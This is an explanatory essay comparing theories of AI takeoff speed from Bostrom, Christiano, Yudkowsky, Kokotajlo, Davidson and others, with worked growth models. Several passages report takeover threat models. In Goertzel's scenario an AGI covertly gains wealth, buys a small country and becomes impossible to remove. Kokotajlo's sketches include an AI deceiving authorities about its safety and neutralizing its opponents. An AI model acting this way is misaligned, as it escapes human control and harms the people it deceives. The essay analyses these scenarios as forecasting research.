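Bostrom gave moderate takeoffs about one page of his sixteen-page chapter on speed, and used it to consider secrecy and upheaval. A small group of insiders might keep a moderate takeoff secret, as in a covert military programme, although intelligence agencies watching for one would probably find the most promising private projects. Alternatively, cheap digital workers might flood the labour market over several years, and laid-off workers might press governments for a guaranteed income or special taxes on firms that used them. He thought the disorder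 might hamper a sensible response or make radical solutions possible, and could give small groups unusual influence.

Bostrom defined his label by duration alone, so it covers both a secret takeoff and a flooded labour market. Only the second gives outsiders time to respond, and they would have to do so during an economic crisis.

Bostrom could not say how many projects would be involved in a moderate takeoff. In a fast takeoff, the first project would almost certainly finish before a rival began, while in a slow one several could advance together. A moderate takeoff, he wrote, is "poised in between". He had found that the leader in past technology races was typically a few months to a few years ahead, about as long as a moderate takeoff lasts. A project with a two-year lead could complete an eighteen-month takeoff before any rival began, but if the lead were only six months, a rival's takeoff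 could overlap with the last twelve.

Bostrom's boundaries moved a little between chapters. In the chapter on speed, fast takeoffs last days at most and slow ones last decades. At the start of the next chapter, fast takeoffs can last weeks and slow ones can take "many years", which narrows the moderate class from both ends.

### Effort divided by difficulty

To estimate which class was likeliest, Bostrom wrote a schematic equation:

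Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort going into the system, weighted by quality. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement; when it is high, a lot of effort yields little progress. The equation is close to a definition, but it is useful because it splits the question of speed into questions about effort and difficulty.

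Bostrom thought that AI might become easier to improve at about the human level. A system that had just learned to read as well as a ten-year-old, but thousands of times faster, could master the Library of Congress within a few weeks. A project that had built human-level software on modest hardware could buy thousands of times as much computing power. Or, if programmers were missing one key insight, an otherwise complete AI might leap past human level once they found it.

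He expected effort to rise at the same time, because promising results would attract money and researchers. Later the AI might reach what he called the crossover, after which most of the effort to improve it comes from the AI itself. Any gain in its ability then also increases that effort.

### A moderate takeoff worked through

Bostrom gave a numerical example that falls within his moderate class, although he did not label it as such. Let *I* be the AI's ability, and let *c* be a constant amount of effort from people outside it. Assume that recalcitrance falls as the AI improves, and equals 1/*I*. While only people are working on the AI, its ability grows at the rate

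*dI/dt* = *c* / (1/*I*) = *cI*,

which is steady exponential growth. Bostrom set the doubling time at eighteen months, roughly in line with the past progress of computer hardware and software. Now let the AI add its own effort, equal to its ability. The rate becomes

*dI/dt* = (*c* + *I*)*I*.

The crossover comes when *I* = *c*, meaning the AI contributes as much as everyone else combined. The AI then takes 18 × log<sub>2</sub>[2*u*/(1 + *u*)] months to become *u* times as capable.

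| Ability compared with the crossover | Months since the crossover |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 7.5 |
| 10 times | 15.5 |
| 100 times | 17.7 |
| 1,000 times | just under 18 |

A thousandfold gain takes a year and a half, which is well within the moderate range. But for more than fifteen of those eighteen months, the AI is less than ten times as capable as it was at the start, and the last tenfold gain takes one week. The equation would give infinite ability at exactly eighteen months, though Bostrom noted that physical limits would intervene before then. People would have over a year of warning if they recognized the takeoff in its early stage, but only days or weeks if they waited for something dramatic.

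The example also leaves out part of the takeoff. Bostrom's definition starts the takeoff at human level, but the eighteen months start at the crossover, which comes later because a single human-level AI would not do as much work as the whole team improving it. Running the same formula backwards gives the missing time. If the AI, on reaching human level, supplies a tenth as much effort as the people do, it takes another 44 months to reach the crossover, and the whole takeoff lasts a little over five years. If it supplies a hundredth, the whole takeoff lasts ten years. Running many copies of the AI would raise its share and shorten the wait. Faster progress by people would shorten both stages in proportion, so if they could double the AI's ability every six months, the thousandfold gain after the crossover would also take six months.

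Bostrom meant the example only as an illustration, and other assumptions about recalcitrance would give other curves. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one, but he did not say whether fast or moderate was more likely. His reasons for expecting effort to rise and difficulty to fall support either, because they imply that growth will accelerate but not how quickly. For people hoping to respond, the difference between fast and moderate takeoffs matters at least as much as the difference between moderate and slow ones.

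### Grace's doubts

Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, laid out the argument in ten steps in *Superintelligence 6*, a post of October 2014. Several steps were assumptions she had to add because the chapter did not state them. In the first half of the argument, effort rises and difficulty stays level or drops when AI reaches human level, so the AI gets to the crossover. In the second, effort climbs with the AI's own ability and difficulty does not grow much, so the AI becomes superintelligent. Grace gave the duration of each half, and of the whole, as "minutes to years". That range runs from the fastest takeoff Bostrom considered to the slowest moderate one.

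She did not think the argument held, and she thought it was weakest about the period before the crossover. Bostrom needed either explosive growth while people were still doing most of the work or a crossover close to human level. She used Google to show how far away a crossover might be. Suppose its engineers make searching 10% faster, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working time on searches. The company saves 0.05% of its working time, so its next improvement comes only slightly sooner. To get strong feedback, Google would have to provide almost everything its employees relied on, from help organizing their thoughts to driving their cars.

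Grace also checked whether attention and money speed up a technology as much as Bostrom assumed. She chose renewable energy as her example before looking at the data. Government funding had jumped around 1980 after the oil crisis, but the measures of technical progress she found were surprisingly unrelated to funding, and some were almost straight lines. This is only one example, which she had not investigated further, but it suggests that a surge of investment when AI reaches human level would not necessarily speed up progress much.

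One commenter in the reading group questioned the sudden fall in difficulty. The commenter argued that if reading the internet makes an AI much more capable, its developers will have had it do so long before it reaches human level, and will have bought the extra hardware by then too. Later practice supports this objection. Developers now train large language models on enormous amounts of text from the start. As a result, much of the stored knowledge that Bostrom expected to cause a leap has instead contributed to the slower progress beforehand.

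Another commenter accepted that effort would increase but noted that effort increases in many fields without one project coming to rival the rest of the world. The commenter asked how much it would grow and where the crossover would be. Without those two numbers, Bostrom's equation is compatible with a takeoff of almost any length.

### Goertzel's semi-hard takeoff

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel was more specific about the speed of takeoff and, unusually, about how the AI would gain power. In *Semihard Takeoff* (2014), he argued that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) was far more likely to go from slightly below human level to massively above it over a few years, with help from people and institutions, than in five minutes. He called the slower path a semi-hard takeoff. He dismissed the five-minute scenario because somebody would probably notice if the AGI ordered a lot of hardware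 or behaved strangely on the network.

In Goertzel's example, a power-hungry AGI of about human level first makes a fortune on the financial markets by combining its own judgement with statistical software and huge databases. It considers an open bid for power too risky, so it uses the money to win over the leaders of a country that is easy to buy, such as Azerbaijan. There it pays and educates people to work for it while it researches how to improve itself. The country attacks nobody, and it grows richer by selling software and patenting inventions. It also builds up its defences, perhaps with nuclear weapons. Goertzel doubted that the United States would risk a world war to destroy a peaceful country for being clever and getting rich. With this protection, the AGI develops into a superintelligence.

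The AGI might not have to plan this. Goertzel expected that once early systems were useful, governments and companies would put them into as many roles as possible, for profit and prestige, until removing them was no longer feasible.

Hanson had also expected machines to become thoroughly integrated into the human economy, and saw this as a reason not to fear them. Goertzel thought the same integration would make an AGI impossible to remove. Both could be right, because people who depend on machines and trade with them may well live in peace with them, but can no longer switch them off if the relationship goes wrong. In Goertzel's account, this happens while the AGI is still near human level, so people lose control early in the takeoff and cannot regain it in the years that follow.

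Goertzel's case against the five-minute version is weaker. A commenter pointed out that researchers often leave AI systems running overnight, and that the people in a position to stop an AGI might want it to take off. Goertzel's own scenario also runs for years in view of foreign governments, which have far longer to notice it than a laboratory would have in five minutes. It works only if governments that notice still hold back because each has something to lose by acting. He supplied a motive for inaction in one imagined country but did not consider what rival powers might do short of nuclear war, such as cutting off its trade or computer chips.

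Goertzel suspected that superhuman AGIs would do more good than harm on average, and said he would trust a well-designed one more than a national government that owned the smartest near-human system. The danger he took most seriously was in the middle years, when an AGI would still need human cooperation and would bargain for it. Some people would ask in return for things that were destructive to others.

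### Months are hard, years are soft

Bostrom's "moderate" and Goertzel's "semi-hard" competed with an older pair of terms, "soft" and "hard". The wiki of LessWrong, the online forum Yudkowsky founded, defined both in its article *AI takeoff*. It said that a soft takeoff lasts years or decades, perhaps because the AI needs more computing power than is available or has to wait for experience of the real world, and that a hard takeoff lasts minutes, days or months. LessWrong's current page on the subject still uses this division.

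LessWrong's boundary between hard and soft takeoff falls in the middle of the intermediate range. A nine-month takeoff counts as hard, like a nine-minute one, and a three-year takeoff counts as soft, like a thirty-year one. Bostrom would call both the nine-month and three-year takeoffs moderate. The takeoff of a few years that Goertzel described would count as soft on LessWrong, although he gave it a name that put it closer to hard.

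The wiki also defined its labels by more than speed. It described a hard takeoff as local and outside human control, and a soft one as easier to make safe because people could maintain control of the AI's ascent. Anybody who used the terms this way assumed that people would stay in control of a takeoff lasting several years. Goertzel's scenario takes a few years and nobody controls the AGI, so it fits neither description.

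## Christiano's definition of slow takeoff by economic doublings

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, proposed a definition of slow takeoff that people could check against economic statistics. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. If the one-year doubling comes without that earlier doubling, the takeoff is fast. Christiano expected the same order at other speeds, such as an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

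The four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval begins. Without that condition, almost every takeoff would count as slow, because when output doubles in one year, it has normally also at least doubled over the four years ending with that year.

World output currently doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Doubling in four years would take growth of 19% a year. Christiano asked whether the world would spend years growing at such rates before it grew much faster. In the fast takeoff he argued against, growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% "without stopping at 30%/year".

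Christiano associated fast takeoff with a breakthrough in a small group, and slow takeoff with continuous acceleration across the economy or within a large firm. His definition depends only on growth, so a takeoff could be slow and still be local if one company produced most of the extra output.

### A slightly worse AI comes first

Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AI before anybody builds an extremely powerful one. He also argues that the slightly worse AI would already transform the world, affecting growth and military power almost as much as the extremely powerful one. Extremely powerful AI would therefore arrive when the world was already changing very fast and people were aware of it.

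Christiano applied the same argument to investment. If a company could raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier somebody could have raised half as much to train an AI that would only transform the economy, and earned enormous profits for those six months. A fast takeoff requires investors to have missed that opportunity.

Christiano thought this pattern had a good historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He considered the evolution of humans from chimpanzee-like apes the best evidence against his view. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts that step at about seven million of the 500 million years of animal evolution. The same fraction of AI's history since 1955 is about one year. A chimp-level AI would be nearly useless to the economy, so if AI went from that level to human level in a year, output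 would have no time for a four-year doubling.

Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology. Large improvements in those abilities could therefore go unused for a long time, then appear quickly once they helped an animal survive. AI developers select for usefulness all along, so they should find such improvements early. Yudkowsky answered that evolution had still produced a small change to the brain that made a huge range of new abilities possible, so changes like that must exist. The human case shows that a jump is possible, but it doesn't show whether AI developers would find and sell weaker versions first, as Christiano argued.

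The two-step argument also gives only the order of events. Yudkowsky complained that "before" could mean five days before rather than five years before. If the weaker AI arrives only a week earlier, the economy has no time to respond. Deriving a gap of years from Christiano's argument also requires an estimate of how fast AI is improving at that stage.

### Why "slow" means an earlier impact

Christiano headed one part of his post "Slower takeoff means faster progress". "Slow" here describes how gradually the change builds up, not how long people wait for it. The heading makes sense if extremely powerful AI arrives on the same date either way, say 2040. In a fast takeoff, the economy of 2036 looks much like today's. In a slow takeoff, weaker AI has already begun to transform the economy by then, so AI has had more impact by any given year before 2040.

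Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous. He wrote in 2021 that people who expected slow takeoffs usually also expected extremely powerful AI to come later. They therefore expected large impacts to be further away than he did, even if those impacts came earlier relative to superintelligence. He was right that the date of superintelligence isn't really fixed, since it depends on the same assumptions about AI as the takeoff does. But Christiano's comparison still isolates the disagreement, which was about how much would happen before superintelligence.

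Christiano's definition also changes what a slow takeoff means for safety. In the period before very powerful AI, governments and companies would be trying to control AI during the fastest economic change in history, while new technologies altered the balance of power.

### A worked example

The following model is an illustration and not Christiano's own. Suppose world output *Y* follows

*dY/dt* = *aY*<sup>1+*b*</sup>,

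where *a* sets the pace and *b* measures how strongly a larger economy speeds up its own growth. If *b* is 0, output grows by a constant percentage each year. If *b* is positive, the growth rate rises with output, and output becomes infinite on a definite date, the blow-up. Real output cannot become infinite, so the blow-up only marks the latest point at which the model could still apply.

Solving the equation gives the time left before the blow-up as 1/(*abY<sup>b</sup>*), so each doubling of output divides the time left by 2<sup>*b*</sup>. If a doubling takes *w* years and ends *R* years before the blow-up, then *w* + *R* = 2<sup>*b*</sup>*R*, which gives *R* = *w*/(2<sup>*b*</sup> − 1).

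Each doubling also takes 1/2<sup>*b*</sup> as long as the one before it. After a four-year doubling, the next one takes 4/2<sup>*b*</sup> years. Christiano's definition requires that next doubling to take at least a year, which is true exactly when *b* is at most 2.

| *b* | Successive doublings, starting with the four-year one | Time from the start of the four-year doubling to the blow-up | Slow by Christiano's definition? |
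|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 years, 2.8 years, 2 years, 17 months | 13.7 years | Yes |
| 1 | 4 years, 2 years, 1 year, 6 months | 8 years | Yes |
| 2 | 4 years, 1 year, 3 months, 3 weeks | 5.3 years | Yes, just |
| 3 | 4 years, 6 months, 3 weeks, 3 days | 4.6 years | No |

A slow takeoff in this sense can therefore be over in a few years. At *b* = 2, only sixteen months remain after the four-year doubling ends. The one-year doubling takes twelve of them, and all later growth happens in the last four. The difference between slow and fast is also smaller than the words suggest, since the whole process, counted from the start of the four-year doubling, takes 5.3 years at *b* = 2 and 4.6 years at *b* = 3.

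If growth followed such a curve, economists would see the blow-up coming. With *b* = 1, the growth rate would pass 5% a year two decades before the blow-up, and with *b* = 2, one decade before. By the start of the four-year doubling, the rate would be between 9% and 13%. This warning depends on the assumption that output follows one smooth curve, and critics of Christiano's definition mostly attacked that assumption.

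Christiano had chosen a ratio of four to one because he believed it would exceed any historical precedent. A reader pointed out that the research group AI Impacts had found two exceptions in one dataset of world output, both around the time of the switch to farming, which Hanson had counted as a change of growth era. In both cases, output had doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. Christiano accepted the correction but doubted the figures, which rest on rough estimates of ancient populations.

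### The 2021 exchange

In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on Christiano's post, then discussed it with him in an online chat. Yudkowsky did not think the jump from 3% growth to 3,000% described his view. He expected the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds.

Regulation was one reason Yudkowsky doubted that AI would produce much economic growth before it became dangerous. Researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, he argued, but then spent years getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would make little difference. He also thought that building more housing and allowing more migration could add enormously to output without any AI, but laws restricted both. A hostile AI wouldn't have to wait for approval as a product does, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports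 that he seriously expected AI might destroy the world before ordinary people could buy a self-driving car.

Christiano listed things that AI could still improve, including factories, solar panels, robots, computer chips, mining equipment and power lines. He thought some countries might refuse to build them, but that the whole world was unlikely to. He also thought AI did not have to reach every business. He imagined Google and its peers growing from around 1% of the American economy each to a combined 10–20%, largely by investing in AI and the hardware to run it.

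Regulation is a good reason to expect economic output to lag behind AI, but a weaker reason to expect growth to stay at 5%. A rule that lowers a country's growth by half a percentage point can last for decades with little opposition. The same rule would be much harder to keep if it lowered growth by 20 points and a neighbouring country had dropped it. The lag could still be long enough to matter if AI went from useful to overwhelming in two or three years.

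#### Precedents

Yudkowsky and Christiano also traded historical examples. Yudkowsky cited the first aeroplane, nuclear weapons, Bitcoin and DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicted the shapes of proteins far better than its predecessor. He argued that each had a precursor that shared most of its ideas but had nothing like its effect. Christiano preferred the agricultural and industrial revolutions, ships, computers and chess programs, which all improved fairly steadily. He thought jumps happened mainly in neglected fields, where a large team could suddenly outdo a lone programmer, and he expected AI to attract too much investment, trillions of dollars, to be neglected.

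AI Impacts had looked for jumps in 38 technological trends and found ten events that caused large, well-supported ones. It had searched for trends likely to contain jumps, so those figures do not give a general rate. In a comment on a later discussion between Yudkowsky, Christiano and others, the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to estimate that rate and got 24%. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought the starting estimate for AI should be lower, perhaps 5%. He saw no equivalent in AI to the entirely new physics behind nuclear weapons. He also pointed to the field's age, about sixty years, and argued that a jump at human level in particular was less likely than a jump at some point.

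These estimates bear on discontinuity, and only indirectly on duration.

#### How fast at the crossover?

Christiano estimated the length of takeoff from how fast AI would be improving when its contribution to progress caught up with people's. Researchers could measure how long AI took to become twice as useful, and he guessed that this doubling time would then be about a year rather than weeks. He saw no reason for AI to overtake people only after it had become vastly faster than them. Human culture, by comparison, overtook biological evolution as a source of change when the two were about equally fast.

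He expected progress to speed up after that. Once AI had doubled the speed of the whole field, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long, the whole series takes two years. This matches the *b* = 1 row of the table from its one-year doubling onwards, although Christiano was describing progress in AI, not world output. The end of his slow takeoff therefore falls well within the intermediate tempo.

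Christiano also argued that a much faster takeoff was unlikely. If one AI could foom in a day, then an AI built years earlier could have foomed in a month and finished first. Repeating the argument suggests that the first runaway would be about as slow as a runaway can be. The argument works only if the ability to self-improve comes in degrees, and Yudkowsky denied that it does. He again compared it to a nuclear chain reaction, in which multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 have completely different results.

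The results differ in the long run, but neither factor produces rapid change. At 1.001, a reaction needs 693 generations to double. If each round of AI improvement took a day, the first doubling would take almost two years. A runaway just above the threshold can be slow, and how quickly it speeds up depends on how fast the factor rises. Yudkowsky expected developers to raise the factor quickly by adding computing power, but that is an assumption about their behaviour and does not follow from the threshold.

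Christiano saw one clear route to a sudden takeoff, a delay in using AI to speed up AI research. If people refused to use it this way, or couldn't for reasons unrelated to its ability, and later started, he thought a hard takeoff very likely because the unused ability would take effect all at once.

#### One chance in three

Christiano gave fast takeoff, by his own definition, about a one-in-three chance, and gave the more extreme kind that Yudkowsky expected a 10–20% chance. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave slow takeoff a 69% chance, which had fallen about 4% after the debate.

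Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a prediction that would test their disagreement. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky said that AI-driven growth of that size would suggest Christiano's forecast was starting to come true, but he could not offer a comparable sign for his own forecast because both men expected steady progress until near the end. They eventually bet on how soon an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, with Yudkowsky giving an early win a slightly higher probability than Christiano did. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025, but those scores are little evidence of how output will grow.

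Yudkowsky's more basic objection was that a four-year doubling wouldn't save anybody. He could imagine early AI persuading voters to allow open borders and new housing, and world output doubling as a result, but he thought later AI would still kill everybody. His point applies to any economic measure, because growth shows how much AI has been used but not whether people can control it.

### Gradual AI, sudden output

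Even if AI improves smoothly, its effect on output can appear abruptly. The post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues this by dividing the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. The AI part may grow quickly for years while still too small to affect total output. By the time it is large enough to notice, it may be close to making up most of the economy.

Christiano's reply to the post gives a simple model in which AI can fully replace human workers, so total output is AI output plus human output. If AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output. Over the previous four years, AI output grows from almost nothing to 100% of human output, which nearly doubles the total. A little growth in human output makes up the difference, so the takeoff barely counts as slow.

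The next table extends his model to other growth rates, as an illustration. Human output stays constant throughout.

| Yearly growth of AI output | AI output, relative to human output, when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth of total output over the four years before |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Never reaches a one-year doubling | – |
| 2.5-fold | 200% | 185% |
| 3-fold | 100% | 98% |
| 4-fold | 50% | 50% |
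| 10-fold | 12.5% | 12.5% |

AI output grows at a constant rate on each of these paths, so none of them contains a discontinuity. But the takeoff counts as slow at 2.5-fold growth and fast at 4-fold growth. At 10-fold growth, the world economy expands by an eighth over four years and then doubles within one year.

When he replied, Christiano believed that AI's economic output was more than tripling each year. He raised his probability of fast takeoff to 40–50%, but most of that was now for cases close to the boundary between slow and fast takeoff. He gave less than a 10% chance to scenarios in which AI jumps from having little effect to having overwhelming power.

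He also thought the model exaggerated the speed. AI and people would complement each other for a while, since AI might handle short tasks but still need people for long ones. He gave about a 30% chance that this alone would make takeoff clearly slow. Computers and large training experiments would remain scarce even if labour became abundant, and the rapid rise in investment that had driven recent growth could not continue forever.

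Other considerations pointed towards a faster takeoff. Companies might put half of all AI labour into improving AI, while only a small minority of people do that work. AI research would then speed up once AI could do the work of millions of people, long before it could do the work of billions. Christiano thought the biggest open question was how much AI would earn before it became transformative. If it earned tens of trillions of dollars a year, takeoff would very probably be slow by his definition. If it earned tens or hundreds of billions, the result would depend strongly on how one valued speculative investment in AI.

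That last condition is a weakness in the definition. If an AI company spends a year building a much better AI and sells nothing, official statistics record some of its spending on staff and equipment, but not what the new AI will turn out to be worth. Christiano suggested imagining alien accountants who looked at the Earth and valued its assets correctly. He thought a fast takeoff was fairly unlikely by that measure, but nobody publishes such valuations, so using them would sacrifice the definition's main attraction, which was that people could check it.

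Measured output may also respond slowly because of the economy's makeup. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen points to cost disease, in which sectors with little productivity growth come to make up a larger share of the economy. Much of present output comes from inefficient sectors that governments run or subsidize, and Cowen does not expect them to adopt AI quickly or use it well. If half the economy did not grow, the other half would have to triple in four years for the total to double.

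Cowen's argument is persuasive about output but not about AI research, because the companies doing that research adopt AI faster than almost anyone. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* makes the related argument that if governments keep AI out of fields such as housing and medicine, the world could have very strong AI tools for some time without becoming much richer. Christiano's definition would not count that period as part of a slow takeoff.

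### Losing control before growth accelerates

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, objected that output is the wrong thing to measure, even when the measurement is accurate. He wrote that people who worry about AI should care most about the point of no return, when they lose most of their ability to reduce the risk. That point might come when an AI builds weapons, or years earlier, when people make a decision they can no longer reverse.

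Faster growth and the point of no return might require different AI abilities and take different amounts of time. For AI to speed up the whole economy, companies have to design products, build factories and displace established competitors, and the AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces. One very capable AI might be enough to gain political power, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run.

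An AI might not need to seize power. If a safety method failed and left it with bad aims, it would only need to persuade the authorities that the method had worked, which many respected people would probably be saying already. Kokotajlo also mentioned persuasion tools that ruin public debate, and a cold war in which countries hoard their best AI instead of selling it. In each case, people could lose control while economic output was still growing normally.

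Kokotajlo's historical precedent was European colonialism. Hernán Cortés took about two years to conquer Mexico. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth did not clearly accelerate until the nineteenth century. Christiano had compared slow takeoff to an industrial revolution running 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo answered that in the actual Industrial Revolution, much of the world had lost its independence before growth took off.

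A commenter on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* challenged the dates. Britain's population had grown by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, which was already fast by historical standards, and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Growth in the conquering countries had therefore begun to accelerate before 1700. The commenter translated this into modern terms as American output doubling in fifteen years and then again in seven. Kokotajlo accepted that the precedent supported him less than he had thought, and that output in the leading countries was a better measure than world output. He still thought the two events could happen separately.

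Kokotajlo later reported that Christiano remained unconvinced too. Christiano expected AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies could deploy each version widely in the months or years before a much better one replaced it. That is plausible for software, which millions of people can start using on the same day, but less so for anything that needs new factories. Matthew Barnett, another commenter, noted that major technologies such as electric power can reduce output at first, because firms have to reorganize before they benefit.

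Kokotajlo proposed instead defining slow takeoff by conditions before the point of no return. Under his definition, takeoff is slower to the extent that small AI failures give warning of large ones, different projects use different kinds of AI, many people are worried, progress is spread across many projects, and the world is already changing in strange ways. These conditions are closer to what people need to respond, but they are hard to measure, and he acknowledged that they lack precise criteria.

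He then described a takeoff that is fast by his definition but slow by Christiano's. A government requisitions a country's main computing centres and quickly builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI is clever enough to neutralize its opponents, so the point of no return passes quickly and with little warning. But the AI is too expensive to transform the economy, and shortages of computing power slow its later progress. World output doubles over four years before it doubles in one, so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition, even though people lose control near the start of it.

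Kokotajlo's scenarios show that people cannot judge how much time they have left from the date of a four-year doubling. In his example the doubling comes after it is too late, and in the case Yudkowsky expects it never comes. The scenarios are only sketches, and Kokotajlo did not claim that people would certainly lose control before the doubling.

### Continuous, but over in a few years

Raemon, a writer on LessWrong, criticized the word "slow" in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* (2024). People were using it to mean smooth, but he had long assumed that a slow takeoff took more calendar time than a fast one. He suspected that a smooth takeoff would on average be over sooner, because developers would use AI to improve AI throughout, rather than making little serious use of it until near the end, as in a sudden takeoff.

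Raemon feared that policymakers would hear "slow takeoff" and conclude they had plenty of time. He preferred "smooth" and "sharp", or the older "soft" and "hard". One reader, who had taken "fast" to mean the steepness of the curve, agreed that people should drop unclear terms. Another thought "smooth" missed the most important quantity, the time between the first AI able to transform the economy and the first that was far better than people at everything. Steady scaling could make that time very short. Another suggestion was to name the unit, as in "months-long takeoff" or "years-long takeoff".

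The 2008 debate contrasted a local foom with growth shared across the economy. Christiano's definition instead contrasts two patterns of growth, and either can include a continuous takeoff lasting only a few years. In the *b* = 2 example, takeoff is slow by his definition, yet output goes from the start of a one-year doubling to the blow-up in sixteen months. In the model of AI and human output, 4-fold yearly growth makes the takeoff fast, although AI takes 3.3 years to go from matching all human output to producing a hundred times as much.

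*Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares such a takeoff to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but steep. The researcher Tom Davidson, whose model prompted the comparison, thought "slow" was the wrong word for a process that might take about three years. He measured takeoff by the share of human work that AI could do, so his measure didn't depend on the economy adopting AI first.

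### Output in late 2026

Takeoff has not visibly begun by the measure Christiano chose. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Axios, November 2026). That figure is the government's estimate of 25 November, which was revised upward partly because of business investment in AI. At 4.3% a year, output would take more than sixteen years to double. For world output to double in four years, the whole world economy would have to grow more than four times as fast.

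In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centers had so far raised US output by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. The buildout is set to be among the largest peacetime investment booms in American history, but most of the money goes on imports. Both estimates measure the effects of spending on AI, not the work that AI does. Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026), output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the past two years.

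Both sides of the 2021 exchange can accept these numbers. Yudkowsky expected growth to look ordinary until the end, and Christiano expected the same until AI was a large enough part of the economy. In the model where AI output grows 4-fold a year, total output would look normal three years before its first one-year doubling, because AI would still be producing less than 1% as much as people do.

The figures limit how soon a slow takeoff could be under way. Suppose that world output grew by 3% in both 2025 and 2026. To complete a four-year doubling by the end of 2028, it would have to grow by about 37% in both 2027 and 2028. If, before then, AI became able to double world output within a year, the takeoff would almost certainly be fast by Christiano's definition, even if AI had improved at a steady rate.

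## Davidson's compute-based model of a takeoff lasting years

Christiano's definition of slow takeoff depends on how quickly the economy puts AI to use. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Davidson, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, reached his figure of about three years by calculating how quickly AI itself would improve. He first estimated how much more computing developers would need to train an AI that can do all cognitive work than one that can do a fifth of it, then simulated how long they would take to get that much more.

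### What Davidson took from Bio Anchors

Davidson built on a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, usually called *Bio Anchors*. Cotra estimated how much computing would be enough to train an AI that transforms the economy with 2020 algorithms, based on trends in machine learning and comparisons with biological systems. She then projected when someone could afford a training run of that size.

Researchers measure computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Davidson's median estimate for training an AI able to do every cognitive task was 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP, as given in the full version of his work, *Takeoff speeds report*. This was ten times Cotra's figure, because he thought such an AI would be harder to build than one that transforms the economy. The largest publicly known training run in mid-2022 had used about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so his estimate was some 300 billion times larger.

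Developers don't have to make up the whole difference with chips, because better algorithms get more out of each operation. Davidson combines the two as *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If algorithms become ten times as efficient, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP counts as 10<sup>26</sup>. For the largest training run,

Effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency.

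Cotra's method gives a date for one level of AI capability. Davidson added a second, lower level so that he could calculate the time between them. He also added feedback, in which AI that can do only some tasks already helps improve algorithms and chips and enlarges the economy that pays for training. In Cotra's projections, which lack this feedback, effective compute at first grows by 0.36 orders of magnitude a year. At that pace, a ten-thousandfold increase takes eleven years.

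### From 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks

Davidson measured takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them. Cognitive tasks are any work that can be done remotely, plus the mental parts of other jobs, such as a plumber's diagnosis of a leak. He weighted each task by how much people earned from it in 2020. AI can "readily" automate a task if companies could profitably hand it to AI within a year by making it a priority, and if there are enough chips to run AI in place of everyone who does the task.

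Davidson acknowledged that his starting point of 20% is fairly arbitrary. He thought 5% was too low, because a single success such as self-driving vehicles might account for it, and 50% too high, because AI might already have transformed the world by then. World output is about $100 trillion a year and about half of it goes to workers, so at 20%, AI could add roughly $10 trillion a year.

Davidson's takeoff ends close to where Bostrom's starts. Davidson chose the earlier period because he thought people disagreed more about it.

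The measure has two practical weaknesses. Nobody can easily observe what share of tasks AI could do, as opposed to the share it already does. The economy also has no fixed list of tasks, because people invent new kinds of work. Davidson treated new work as a new use for the tasks AI cannot yet do, which become more important as AI takes over the others. That works if the new jobs resemble the old ones. Otherwise, AI could master every task that existed in 2020 while people still did essential work invented since. The fastest growth in Davidson's model, which comes when no human work is left in AI research, would then arrive later than he calculated.

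### How large is the gap?

Davidson's best guess was that training the 100% AI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the 20% AI, though he thought anything from 10 to 100 million times as much was plausible.

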